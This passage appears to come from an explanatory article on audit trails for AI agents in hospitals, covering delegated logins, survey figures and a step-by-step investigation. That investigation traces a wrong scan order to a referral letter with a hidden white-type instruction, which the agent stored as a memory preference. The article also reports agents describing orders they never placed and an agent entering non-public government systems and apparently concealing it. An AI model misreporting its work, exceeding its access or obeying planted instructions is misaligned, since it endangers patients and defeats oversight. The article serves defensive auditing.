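- **The model version and its instructions.** A vendor may update either one overnight, and a test on today's version may not reproduce yesterday's mistake.
- **The tool calls and their results.** These show whether the agent actually placed an order or only described one in its note.
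- **The person on whose behalf it acted.** The log should also show who approved the result, and what was on the screen when they did.

Ordinary software has to write the audit log entries because a model's own account of its work is not reliable enough. In PhysicianBench, agents sometimes described orders they had never placed. The agent also must not be able to edit the log. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that last summer an OpenAI agent researching public health spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government network and appeared to try to hide what it had done.

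Storage should not be a serious obstacle. Duke's staff gave Scout 80,465 tasks, which would come to about 40 billion tokens at roughly half a million tokens per task. At four characters per token, that is about 160 gigabytes of text, which fits on a laptop.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because the log becomes a second copy of many patients' charts. A hospital has to restrict access to it and decide how long to keep it. The log would also contain any hidden instruction the agent read, so a hospital that uses another AI model to review its logs could expose that model to the same attack.

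### Agents that work under a clinician's login

An audit trail helps little if it doesn't show whether the agent or the doctor read or changed a record. Many hospitals let agents use a clinician's identity, which gives the agents access to the same records without new accounts.

The best available figures come from a survey of 250 US health care leaders for Imprivata, which sells login-management software. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 35% of their organisations ran agents under clinicians' delegated identities. Another 46% used both these and service accounts, which are accounts for software, and 16% used only service accounts.

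The survey also found that 28% of organisations had agents in production and 44% were testing them. In 72%, staff at least occasionally deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Yet 86% of the leaders were fairly confident they could fully control what agents did. Brinsa notes that the published report omits how people were recruited and how many declined to take part. Imprivata also has a product to sell, which is another reason to treat the exact percentages with some caution.

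When an agent works under a doctor's delegated identity, the software could log both names in separate fields, showing, for example, that the agent opened a chart for Dr. Lee. If the log shows only that Dr. Lee opened it, she might get the blame for an order she never saw, or blame the agent for a change she made herself. A thief with her password would also be harder to spot, because opening hundreds of charts in an hour would look like the agent's normal work.

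When agents use a shared service account, the log records that software acted but not who asked it to. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports that 43% of organisations in a survey not limited to health care relied on shared service accounts for agents, and over two-thirds could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Health care may be doing somewhat better. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* reports that nearly half of health care respondents in another survey registered and authorised AI identities separately from human ones.

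Old permissions can expose patient information even when nobody misuses them. In 2024, an AI note-taker joined an Ontario hospital's online meeting through the calendar of a doctor who had left 15 months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. A log entry under that doctor's name would have identified someone who was not at the meeting.

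Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that hospitals should give agents credentials that work only for one task and a limited time. Such credentials would have kept the note-taker out. If each credential also had its own number, investigators could search for that number to find everything the agent did in that task.

### Tracing a wrong order to a planted letter

Suppose everything in a 66-year-old woman's chart is true. The clinic's agent summarises the chart and drafts an order for a scan with dye, which a cardiologist signs. Just before the scan, a radiographer notices that her kidney function is 25, which the summary did not mention.

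An ordinary log would show only that the cardiologist's account opened the chart and signed the order. With a complete agent log, the clinic could investigate like this:

1. **Find the task.** The order has a task number, which leads to everything the agent read and did before drafting it.
2. **Check what the model received.** The retrieved passages include the kidney result of 25, so the search worked. They also include a saved preference that the clinic no longer wants weak kidney function flagged.
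3. **Find the source of the preference.** The agent saved it three weeks earlier while summarising the referral letter about the man with chest pain. The clinic's stored copy of the letter contains the instruction in white type.
4. **Contact the sender.** The letter arrived from the family doctor's account on an exchange network, but the doctor's own copy has no hidden text. The clinic needs the practice's log to find out who changed it.
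5. **Find the other patients.** The agent loaded the same preference while summarising 340 other charts. In 22 of them, the latest kidney result was below 30. A doctor reviews these first and cancels three more scans.
6. **Follow the copies.** Clinicians pasted some of the summaries into notes, and other hospitals requested some of those notes. The clinic corrects its own notes and warns the hospitals.
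7. **Look for more letters.** The clinic searches all its stored documents for the same sentence, and checks everything else that came from that account.

The clinic should delete the preference as soon as it finds it, but keep a copy of the letter and the memory entry as evidence. It should also add corrections to the affected notes without erasing the original text, so that later readers can see which decisions relied on it.

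The log shows that the model received the preference, but not that the preference caused the omission. Agents also leave out important facts when nobody has tampered with the records. To test the cause, the clinic could rerun the task on the same model version, 20 times with the preference and 20 times without it. If the kidney warning is missing from 18 summaries in the first group and one in the second, the preference almost certainly caused the omission.

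Step 6 is the most likely to fail. If a clinician retyped a summary or copied it through a program that the clinic doesn't log, the copy may have no link back to the agent's work. The clinic would then have to search for similar wording, and a missing kidney warning is much harder to find that way than a false sentence.

### False entries that look normal

An audit trail shows who made an entry, but a false entry by an authorised user looks like any other. If Shipman had typed a false complaint of chest pain during a real visit instead of backdating it, the log would have shown a family doctor writing a note about his own patient at the expected time.

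The log would not have exposed the errors in Lind Weaver's chart either, since staff who believed the impostor was Weaver had good reason to open it. In Kaiser's case, a log would confirm which doctor wrote each addendum and when, but nobody disputed that.

Patterns across many log entries can reveal more than a single entry. If doctors repeatedly add profitable diagnoses a few days after the billing department queries them, an auditor can find those cases in the log and check the original visits. One false sentence that a doctor writes at the right time, in the right chart, leaves no such pattern. Exposing it would take evidence from outside the log, such as a laboratory's own result or the patient's account of the visit.
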